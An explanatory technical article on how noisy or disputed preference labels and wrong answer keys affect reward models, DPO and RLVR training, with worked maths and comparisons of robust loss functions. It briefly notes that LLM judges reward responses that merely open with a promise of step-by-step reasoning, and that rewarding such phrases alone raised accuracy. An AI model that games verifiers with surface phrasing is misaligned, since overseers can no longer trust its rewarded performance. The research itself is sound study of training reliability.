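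A more serious problem is that the ratio can penalise careful judgement. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to severe. Suppose five prompts on self-harm become steadily worse. An annotator who rates them 90, 92, 95, 95 and 98 will have a low variance. Another who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95 will have a variance nearly a hundred times larger and a lower average, but may be applying a stable standard that separates mild requests from severe ones. Dividing by each person's overall spread corrects for how much of the scale they use, but not for how much they distinguish between prompts on the same theme.

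Filtering by the ratio could therefore remove a viewpoint along with the noise. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings, so how permissive a rating is depends partly on who gives it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so filtering is unlikely to exclude a whole demographic group. But it could still exclude people who share a tolerant view of borderline requests, since they may differ in age, sex and party. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

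Inconsistent individuals can also produce a stable overall result. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its labels into random halves, estimated preferences from each, and found a reliability of about 0.97 between the halves. Combining many people's judgments largely cancels random fluctuations, but not shared biases.

### A 6–4 split

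The reason annotators disagree matters a lot. For example, in one MultiPref pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer the long response. Let d be the reward for the long response minus the reward for the short one.

A majority label records only that the long response won. Bradley-Terry training minimises −log σ(d), where d is the long response's reward minus the other response's, and this loss keeps falling as d grows. The label therefore pushes the rewards apart exactly as a 10–0 vote would, and only the rest of the training data limits the gap.

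A soft label keeps the proportion, 0.6, as the target. Training then minimises

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d))

which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, or d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The reward model learns that the long response is slightly better. Training on all ten votes as separate examples gives the same target.

Training a separate model for each group requires a record of how each annotator voted. Suppose five of the annotators usually like detail and four of them chose the long response, while the other five usually like brevity and two of them chose it. A model trained on the first group's votes learns a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in favour of the long response, and a model trained on the second group's votes learns a gap of ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41, which favours the short one.

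If one response really is better and each annotator errs 16% of the time, the majority label is the right choice. In a 6–4 split, the odds that the six are correct are (0.84/0.16)², or about 28 to 1, so a target of 0.6 would train the model to be much less certain than it should be. However, only about 5% of pairs would split 6–4 under these assumptions. If such splits are much more common, some pairs must be harder than others, or the annotators must want different things.

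If the annotators have different but stable tastes, the group models are the right choice. The soft label describes the ten people accurately, but a language model trained against it still gets more reward for the long response, regardless of the user. The push towards length is weaker than with a majority label, but users who want short responses still don't get them. Group models can serve these users if the system can identify each user's group.

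If the annotators have no preference, none of the three labels is right and the developer should drop the pair. Ten coin tosses split 6–4 one way or the other 41% of the time. Group models would be especially misleading, since each would fit a pattern to five coin tosses. Constructed preferences are a middle case. If each annotator would pick the long response 60% of the time, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can be a weak preference worth training on, as long as the variation doesn't come from wording or presentation order.

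Asking the same ten people again would help distinguish these cases. If their tastes were stable, the same six would choose the long response. If one response was better and people made random errors in judging it, about eight of the ten would choose the better one, and most of the original dissenters would switch. If they had chosen at random, about half of the ten would switch. But a second round can't distinguish differences in values from lasting mistakes, because someone who doesn't know that a claim is false will probably miss it again.

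Soft labels also need many annotators. With ten votes, an estimated proportion of 0.6 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, which reduces the margin to about 0.2. The three to five labels per pair in datasets such as HelpSteer2 give only a very rough estimate of the true proportion for any one pair, so a model has to learn about disagreement from patterns across many pairs.

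### Choosing a treatment

Kraus and Kroll distinguish three kinds of task and suggest handling disagreement according to the kind. Some tasks, such as counting words, have observable answers. Others, such as classifying images, can be defined by instructions but still contain ambiguous items. The third kind, such as identifying sexist language, calls on people's own beliefs and experience. Developers should resolve disagreement about observable answers and preserve it where judgement or belief is involved. Preference data contains all three kinds. Annotators may disagree about whether a response gives the right date, which is a matter of fact, or whether it should have been shorter, which is usually a matter of taste. A single rule for a whole dataset will therefore treat some pairs wrongly.

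Keeping every label is no safer than taking a majority, since confusion and fatigue also cause disagreement on subjective tasks. A soft label of 0.6 that includes two careless votes misrepresents people's tastes but looks the same as an accurate one. Kraus and Kroll recommend removing as much noise as possible through practice rounds, short tasks and a pilot study in which researchers examine each disagreement, before treating the remaining disagreement as information. Xu and Jurgens criticize much of the research they survey for taking the disagreement in a dataset as given, when poor task design may have caused some of it.

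When variation between annotators is systematic, an annotator's past labels help predict the next one, and a model can learn how that person or group labels. Models that share information across annotators while allowing each to differ have usually worked best, because few people label enough items to train a model on their labels alone. Demographic groups are a poor substitute for an annotator's past labels. In PluriHarms, annotators' traits explained about 2% of the variance in harm ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that a person thinks like the average member of their group.

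Some products need one decision even when people legitimately differ. In Kraus and Kroll's case study, a company had to choose between two filters for keeping controversial questions away from a chatbot. Eighty people, recruited to resemble the product's users, judged 50 questions on which the filters disagreed. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, but most leaned towards calling the questions subjective or value-based, and the researchers chose the stricter filter. The researchers averaged the judgements to describe what users wanted, which did not imply that the minority had misread the questions.

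## What do wrong preference labels do to a model?

When preference labels are wrong at random, a short calculation gives their effect on a reward model. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator would prefer response A to response B, and let ε be the flip rate. A recorded label favours A either because the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or because the annotator preferred B and the label flipped:

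observed probability = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If the true rewards of two responses differ by 2, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.88 that the better response, A, is preferred. With a flip rate ε of 0.2, the labels favour A with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.73. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which is half the true gap. At any flip rate below 0.5, the labels still favour A more than half the time, so with enough labels the reward model ranks the pair correctly.

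Large gaps shrink the most. At ε = 0.2, a gap of 1 falls to 0.57 and a gap of 4 falls to 1.32. No gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, because even a perfect response loses 20% of its comparisons. A reward model trained on such labels therefore has trouble distinguishing a harmful answer from a merely poor one. The shrunken gaps also don't add up. If A is better than B by 2 and B is better than C by 2, then A is better than C by 4, but the labels shrink these gaps to about 1, 1 and 1.3. No three rewards fit all of these gaps, so the model can only approximate them.

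In RLHF, smaller reward gaps also offset less of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the language model changes less than it would have with clean labels.

### What random flips cost in labels

Subtracting ε from the observed share of labels and dividing the result by 1 − 2ε recovers p. The division also multiplies the variance of the sampling error by 1/(1 − 2ε)², so the number of labels needed for a given precision grows by roughly the same factor. The table shows how many labels are needed to estimate p to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, for an evenly matched type of pair.

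| Flip rate | 1/(1 − 2ε)² | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 384 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1,067 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 2,401 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 9,604 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 38,416 |

The factor is higher for one-sided pairs because flips also make their labels less predictable. It is about 5 for p = 0.88 and ε = 0.2.

### Why more data doesn't fix systematic noise

Collecting more labels averages out random flips but reinforces systematic ones. The hurried annotators described earlier choose the longer response in 60% of comparisons, when it deserves to win 50%. Increasing the number of pairs from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the 95% margin of error on that share from about 3 percentage points to 0.3, but the estimate is still 60%. A reward model given only response lengths would learn a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the longer response.

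An overall flip rate also doesn't show which kinds of pairs have the most errors. The reward model learns the correct ranking only if the flip rate stays below half on each kind of pair. If annotators are wrong on 5% of all pairs, but on 60% of pairs that set a short correct answer against a long one with a subtle mistake, the reward model will learn to prefer the long, wrong answer in those pairs.

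### Experiments with injected flips

Gao and colleagues measured the damage from wrong labels by controlling how many there were. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model, used it to generate eight responses to each prompt, and grouped these into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on existing preference data, and treated its "gold" reward as the truth. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the small model on the pairs with DPO, and counted how often its responses received a higher gold reward than the original model's. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue.

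Below a flip rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, where the win rate remained above one half, and did harm only when the labels were random. This pattern fits the table above, in which the number of labels needed rises slowly and then very fast. According to the abstract, a 10-point increase in noise can lower performance by 30 points, but that applies only at high flip rates, near or beyond the top of the 20 to 40% range that Gao and colleagues give for real data.

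They also tried to limit the damage with stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model generally made no difference and sometimes made results worse. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results significantly worse.

At equal flip rates, the three types of noise did about equal harm, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the harm depends on the amount of noise, not the type. But none of their types favours a feature such as length. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested noise that does. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's public dataset, and flipped labels either at random or to favour shorter responses. They measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs that the trained model ranks the same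 way as the label, and compared DPO with Dr.DPO, a 2024 variant designed for noisy labels, and with their own method, GAPO.

| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, flips by length | GAPO, random flips | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
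| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

With DPO, flipping 10% of labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. Dr.DPO held up well against random flips but fell to 44.9%, below chance, at the highest rate of length-based flips. A likely reason is that Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly. This helps when errors are scattered, but when they follow a simple rule, the model may learn the rule, and Dr.DPO would then give less weight to the correct labels.

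These figures are not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' win rates, because reward accuracy measures how well a model ranks existing responses rather than how well it writes. DPO's accuracy under length-based flips also rises from 51.7% to 54.3% and falls back to 52.0%, which suggests that differences of two or three points may be chance. The difference between random and length-based flips at 10% is over ten points, which is too large to dismiss as chance. The type of noise therefore seems to matter little only when the noise favours no feature of the responses. Human labels do favour a feature, though it is usually length rather than brevity.

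GAPO gives less weight to preference pairs whose ranking is easily weakened. To find them, it shifts the model's parameters slightly at each step, in the direction that most reduces the average margin between chosen and rejected responses in a batch, and measures which pairs' margins fall furthest. In a test with 20% of labels flipped at random, 30.1% of labels were wrong in the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, compared with 16.9% in the fifth with the highest. The method therefore somewhat reduces the influence of wrong labels, but most of the pairs it down-weights are labeled correctly. It also roughly doubles the time per training step.

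Random flips also hurt a larger model. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen reference copy of the model. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses with an adjustment for length. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered its score from 32.1% to 25.1%. GAPO's score fell similarly, from 35.7% to 27.8%.

#### A guarantee for well-separated data

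Under some conditions, a large enough dataset can make random flips almost harmless. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), Im and Li proved this for a family of methods that includes DPO. Let N be the number of training examples. Their theorem covers flip rates up to

1/2 − C√(log N / N)

where C is smaller when the examples cluster more tightly. Up to that limit, the share of new examples that the model ranks wrongly stays below a bound that doesn't depend on the flip rate and is close to zero for tightly clustered data. Rearranging the limit shows that N must grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as before, apart from the logarithm.

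The result relies on strong assumptions. The model's internal representations of the prompts must form two tight clusters, far enough apart. All prompts in a cluster must have the same preferred response, a single token, and the two clusters must have opposite preferred responses. Training must also stop after a limited number of steps, which is realistic, since developers rarely train on preferences for long. Im and Li extend the result to labels that are less reliable near the boundary between the clusters, but not to labels biased towards some other feature.

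They checked the clustering with Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that do or don't fit a given personality. The average cosine similarity between a statement's representation and the centre of its own group was 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This is evidence that each group is tightly clustered, but it doesn't show that the two groups are far apart. These statements are also very different from data in which annotators choose between two long answers to an open question and the better answer depends on details of the prompt. For such data, the theorem is better read as an explanation of why models can learn clear preferences from noisy labels than as a guarantee about any particular dataset.

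### Removing or reversing suspect pairs

Gao and colleagues tried to reduce label noise before training by dropping pairs whose two responses had similar gold rewards. When noise was concentrated on these close pairs, filtering improved the trained model even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random, because random flips affect clear and close pairs alike, so the share of wrong labels among the remaining pairs stayed the same. A very strict filter made results worse by leaving too little data. The filter also used the gold reward, which no developer has, so these results are a best case.

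In practice, researchers have to identify suspect labels from the noisy data itself. Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs in Anthropic's public dataset by the average vote of ten reward models, described earlier. The average vote disagreed with the label for about 25% of the training pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. This can happen because most labels are right, and a model learns the common pattern more easily than the exceptions to it.

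As a check, GPT-4 labelled a separate validation set. It agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the strongest support from the vote, 54.4% where the vote was nearly even, and 16.4% among the 500 pairs with the least support. If GPT-4 was right, reversing the labels of those last 500 pairs would raise their accuracy from 16.4% to 83.6%, whereas removing the pairs would discard usable data. Reversing the labels where the vote was nearly even would not improve accuracy.

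Wang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. The two tenths with the least support lowered accuracy on the validation set, and the next two produced models that did no better than guessing. The other six tenths helped considerably, but the one with the strongest support was not the most helpful. Its pairs may differ in such obvious ways that a model learns only crude rules from them, so keeping just the clearest pairs would be a mistake.

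The full method reverses labels that look wrong, softens those that look ambiguous, and requires a larger reward gap where the vote is strong. Wang and colleagues report that this made reinforcement learning more stable and improved the final model. But it would offer little protection against a bias that the reward models share. Ten reward models trained on the hurried annotators' labels would probably all score longer responses higher, so their vote could keep wrong labels and reverse correct ones. GPT-4 would not reveal the problem if it also favoured longer responses.

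### Correcting the loss

Another approach leaves the labels alone and changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Let L(label) be the ordinary loss on a recorded label and L(flipped) the loss if that label were reversed. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L(label) − εL(flipped)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why it works, write L₊ for the loss on the true label and L₋ for the loss on its reverse. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the average corrected loss is

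[(1 − ε)((1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋) + ε((1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊)] / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L₊ / (1 − 2ε) = L₊

The L₋ terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so on average, training on the noisy labels minimises the same loss as training on clean ones. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied this correction to DPO in 2024 and called the result rDPO. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2013 technique for classification with noisy labels.

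The correction removes the bias from flipped labels on average, but it doesn't correct each pair or restore the information that the flips destroyed. At ε = 0.4, the corrected loss is 3L(label) − 2L(flipped), so a wrong label pushes the model hard in the wrong direction, and only right labels on similar pairs can cancel the push. The correction multiplies the difference between the effects of a right and a wrong label by 1/(1 − 2ε), and the resulting variance by the square of that.

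The corrected loss also has no lower bound. With the logistic loss used in reward modelling and DPO, it equals the ordinary loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the reward gap in favour of the recorded label. A model that memorises its training pairs can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening these gaps, even where the label is wrong.

A developer must also supply ε, which is rarely known. In the earlier pair, with a true gap of 2 and a flip rate of 0.2, the labels favor the better response with probability 0.73. The corrected loss gives a gap of about 1.3 if the developer assumes an ε of 0.1, and about 3.1 if the developer assumes 0.25. At 0.3, the implied probability is 1.07, which is impossible, and training widens the gap without limit. Clearer pairs reach this point at lower assumed rates, so even a slight overestimate can make their gaps far too large.

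#### Label smoothing

Label smoothing looks similar but works in the opposite direction. It trains on (1 − ε)L(label) + εL(flipped), adding the second term where the correction subtracts it. This treats every label as one that might be wrong, which discourages the model from becoming too certain. But the noisy labels already understate the true preference, and smoothing understates it further. In the same example, the observed 0.73 becomes a target of about 0.64, and the gap falls from 1 to 0.56. Smoothing can stop a model from memorising wrong labels, but it doesn't undo their effect on the average.

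#### Symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need to know ε by choosing a different loss. They use functions ℓ(z) for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant K, where z is the reward gap in favour of the label. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). With random flips, the average loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

With these losses, flipped labels only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same model minimises it at any flip rate below 0.5. However, these losses recover only the order of responses, not the size of the differences between them. A 55–45 preference and a 95–5 preference both widen the gap between the two responses, and only the limits on training stop it from growing.

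The guarantee also covers an annotator who tends to favour whichever response appears first, because randomly swapping the order of the responses turns this bias into random noise. The guarantee assumes that label flips don't depend on the content of the pair, which Nishimori and colleagues list as a limitation, so it doesn't cover an annotator who prefers longer responses.

#### A flip rate for each pair

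Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption and estimate a separate flip probability, ε_x, for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, lets the language model predict the true preference p, works out what the noisy labels should look like, and compares that with the recorded label:

loss = −log[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)]

A small logistic regression predicts ε_x from the lengths of the two responses, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and their implicit DPO rewards. If ε_x reaches 0.5, the pair has no influence, and above 0.5 the language model learns the reverse of the label.

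Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip probabilities are right, training with their loss leads to the same model as clean data would. They also prove that the estimated flip probabilities converge to the right values if the language model's preferences are already right. They try to avoid this circular dependence by fitting the flip probabilities early in training, when the language model has learned general patterns but has not yet memorised the wrong labels.

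The method's features limit what it can correct, because each has the same value whichever response the annotator chose. For example, the regression uses the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths. It can learn that errors are common when the lengths differ greatly, but not that the errors favour the longer response. For the hurried annotators, who are wrong 20% of the time when the shorter response is better and never when the longer one is, it would estimate an error rate of about 10% in both cases.

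#### Assuming the worst rate

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, published in July, propose a loss for reward models (URM) and a matching one for DPO (UDPO). With Δ for the reward gap and a = ε/(1 − ε), both have the form

loss = −log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)]

Apart from a constant, this is the FA-DPO loss with one flip rate for the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues add a proof that the loss still leads to the right model if the true flip rate is lower than the assumed one, so a developer can safely overestimate the rate. By the same argument, the true rate may vary from pair to pair as long as it never exceeds the assumed rate.

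The proof assumes that every pair has a certain preference, p = 1. The correct reward gap is then infinite, so no guess of the noise rate can make it too large. When p is 0.88, guessing 0.3 instead of 0.2 makes the loss treat a strong preference as certain, as also happens with rDPO. With a guess of 0.4, the loss treats any split of 6–4 or wider as unanimous. The guarantee is therefore useful for labels that record facts, but where annotators legitimately disagree, the loss would erase their differences.

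#### How hard each pair pushes

The losses differ most on labels to which the model gives a low probability. Each pair moves the model in proportion to a weight that depends on the probability the model currently gives the label. The table shows these weights at ε = 0.2.

| Loss | Label has probability 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
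| Corrected loss (rDPO) | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| FA-DPO, UDPO | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

DPO gives extra weight to labels that contradict the model, and once the model is fairly good, these are the labels most likely to be wrong. The corrected loss gives them even more weight and keeps updating the model on pairs it has already learned. The sigmoid, FA-DPO and UDPO losses nearly ignore labels that strongly contradict the model. This protects a good model from wrong labels, but it also makes a model's initial mistakes harder to correct.

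### How the losses compare in practice

Two of these teams tested their loss functions by training 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 models on Anthropic's public dataset, with some labels deliberately flipped. Nishimori and colleagues used 20,000 training pairs and had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained model's answers with reference responses. Wang and colleagues used only the helpfulness data and had GPT-5 compare the trained model's answers with its answers from before preference training. The table gives the win rates in percent for each share of added flips.

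| Loss | Nishimori: 0% | 20% | 40% | Wang: 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | – | – | – |
| Dr.DPO | – | – | – | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 |
| UDPO | – | – | – | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |

Label smoothing did no better than DPO in either study, as the calculation above suggests. The results for rDPO conflict. Nishimori and colleagues gave it the exact rate of added flips and found no benefit, while Wang and colleagues tuned its setting and found a gain of almost 15 points at a 40% flip rate.

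One possible reason is that the added flips come on top of errors already in the data. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random produces a total error rate of 32%, because some flips correct existing errors. In that case, the rate that Nishimori and colleagues supplied to rDPO was too low. When they added no flips, they supplied a rate of zero, which makes rDPO identical to DPO. Tuning could have compensated for this, but it could also have improved the model for reasons unrelated to noise.

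Other results suggest that UDPO's gains over DPO may not come only from correcting for noise. On summaries of Reddit posts with no added flips, Wang and colleagues report a win rate of 72.2% for DPO and 86.3% for UDPO. But IPO, an older method that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one and doesn't estimate the flip rate, reached 86.5%. DPO may have overfitted its training data in this setup, so that almost any regularization would have helped. UDPO's reported average advantage of about 15 points over DPO is therefore a poor measure of how much correcting for noise helps.

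The fall in performance as flips increase is a better measure of how well a method tolerates them. Going from no added flips to 40% lowered DPO's performance by 15.6 points on the helpfulness data, UDPO's by 5.2 and rDPO's by 3.6. On the summaries, the losses were 16.1, 9.1 and 8.6 points. UDPO and rDPO both tolerate random flips much better than DPO, but where UDPO beats rDPO, it has most of that lead with no added flips.

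Reward models showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues had a model write 20 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 and 40% added flips, the responses picked by an ordinary reward model beat the language model's default response only 43.9% of the time. With the URM loss, the picked responses won 58.2% of the time. Nishimori and colleagues found an advantage for symmetric losses in a simpler test with pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit counted as better. At 40% flips, a reward model trained with the sigmoid loss ranked 68.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58.3% for the logistic loss.

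Neither team tried flips that depend on length, the kind that did the most damage in Cho and colleagues' experiment. The results are also weak evidence about large systems, since the models trained on added flips had at most 3 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested models with 8 billion parameters only on the original labels of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. With only the natural errors in those labels, UDPO beat the best existing loss by about 2 points. It won 74.3% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, against 72.7% for IPO and 65.4% for DPO. With Qwen-3-8B it won 60.6%, against 58.3% for rDPO and 56.3% for DPO.

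## Does training on checkable answers tolerate wrong answer keys?

A wrong entry in an answer key affects every response the model writes to that question, whereas a wrong preference label affects one pair of responses. RLVR may also reuse the question hundreds of times. Even so, two studies in 2025 reported that models learned nearly as well from badly corrupted rewards as from correct ones. Later work disputes this, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the errors arise.

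### From a wrong key to a wrong update

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares a model's responses to the same question with one another. Once the verifier has scored a group of responses, GRPO calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

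Suppose a model gives eight responses to the earlier question about how many minutes a 5-kilometre run takes at 6 minutes per kilometre. Five correctly answer 30, two answer 36, and one adds the numbers and answers 11. The table shows each response's advantage under three different keys.

| Answer | Responses | Key is 30 | Key is 36 | Key is 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
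| 36 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0 |

With the correct key, training favours 30. If the key is 36, training discourages all five correct responses and strongly encourages the two that match the key. Their advantage is large because GRPO gives more weight to a success when successes are rare in the group. If the key is 42, no response matches it, every reward is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question.

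### False positives and false negatives

A verifier makes a false positive when it rewards a wrong response and a false negative when it rejects a right one. The key of 36 causes both, but other faults cause only one. A verifier that doesn't recognize "half an hour" as 30 minutes produces false negatives, as does a key that lists only one of several valid answers. Unit tests that cover too few inputs produce false positives, because faulty code can pass them.

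False negatives can be common in mathematics. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis of one training dataset in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based verifier rejected were correct. This figure differs from the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects. For example, if a verifier accepts 50 responses, all correct, and rejects 50, of which 19 are correct, then 38% of the rejected responses are correct, but the false negative rate is 28% (19 of 69 correct responses).

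Using a language model as the verifier can recover some of these responses, but it adds false positives. Cai and colleagues cite false positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for judges such as GPT-4o when a response opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges may make this error less often.

Programming tasks have many correct solutions and far too many possible inputs to test, so their tests are always incomplete. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) expect tests to become less reliable as problems get harder and models write more of the tests. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) point to insufficient test coverage in SWE-bench, which asks models to fix problems in real software. Because SWE-bench is a benchmark rather than a training set, its faults show that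 good tests are hard to write, but not how many training tasks have bad ones.

### Large gains from wrong rewards

In May 2025, Lv, Xie and colleagues reported in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that flipping 40% of the rewards did little harm when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when the rewards were correct. Accuracy also rose above 70% when they rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First, I need to", without checking the answer.

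Two weeks later, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model made large gains even when every answer key was supposed to be wrong. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, before this training. To make the wrong keys, they took the model's most common answer to each training question and kept the questions where that answer was incorrect. They then rewarded the model for giving that incorrect answer. The table compares this with other rewards.

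| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct key | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong key | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with the wrong keys came within 5 points of training with the correct ones. But the random reward also produced most of the gain, and it contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it.

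Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out habits the model had acquired in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It answered 60.9% of problems correctly when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses containing code from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which have different habits, mostly showed little change or got worse with the same rewards.

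According to the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because of clipping, which stops GRPO from pushing a token's probability too far from its starting value in one update. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before clipping stops the push, but clipping never stops its rise because the upper limit, 1.08, is higher than any probability can be. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so a likely token tends to become more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are and teaches it little.

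Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to test problems in the pretraining data. Given the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem word for word and then solved it, while a Llama model did neither. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to shortcuts to memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fit this explanation. Its questions were written after the models' training data ended, and the substitutes for a correct key changed accuracy on them by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, while correct keys did clearly better.

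Under either explanation, a gain over the starting model is poor evidence that RLVR tolerates wrong keys. It is more useful to compare the model with the same model trained on correct keys, preferably on problems it can't have memorised.

### Wrong answers that were right

Zhu and Kang made that comparison after checking whether the supposedly wrong keys in Shao and colleagues' data were wrong. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the two answers were the same but written differently, and the software comparing them failed to match them.

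To clean the full dataset, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem. They then used a symbolic mathematics checker and a GPT-5 judge to find supposedly wrong keys that matched one of those answers. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They read 100 of the judge's final decisions and found no errors. Still, if the true share of correct keys had been 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more only about 1% of the time. Some correct keys may therefore remain, and if so, the measured harm from wrong keys would be too low.

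Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong keys. It scored lower than the same model trained on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had before this training.

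Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were. The 1.5-point loss is smaller than the standard error of about 2 points on a 500-question test, but the steady decline makes it more credible.

Removing the correct keys may not fully explain why the gap grew from 5 points to 9. Shao and colleagues reported results after 300 training steps, while Zhu and Kang trained for about 600. In the longer runs, the model trained on wrong keys peaked at around step 200 and then declined, while the model trained on correct keys kept improving. Stopping earlier would probably have shown a smaller gap. The random rewards never used a key, so the cleaning does not affect that result, which remains unexplained.

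#### Rewarding errors the model already makes

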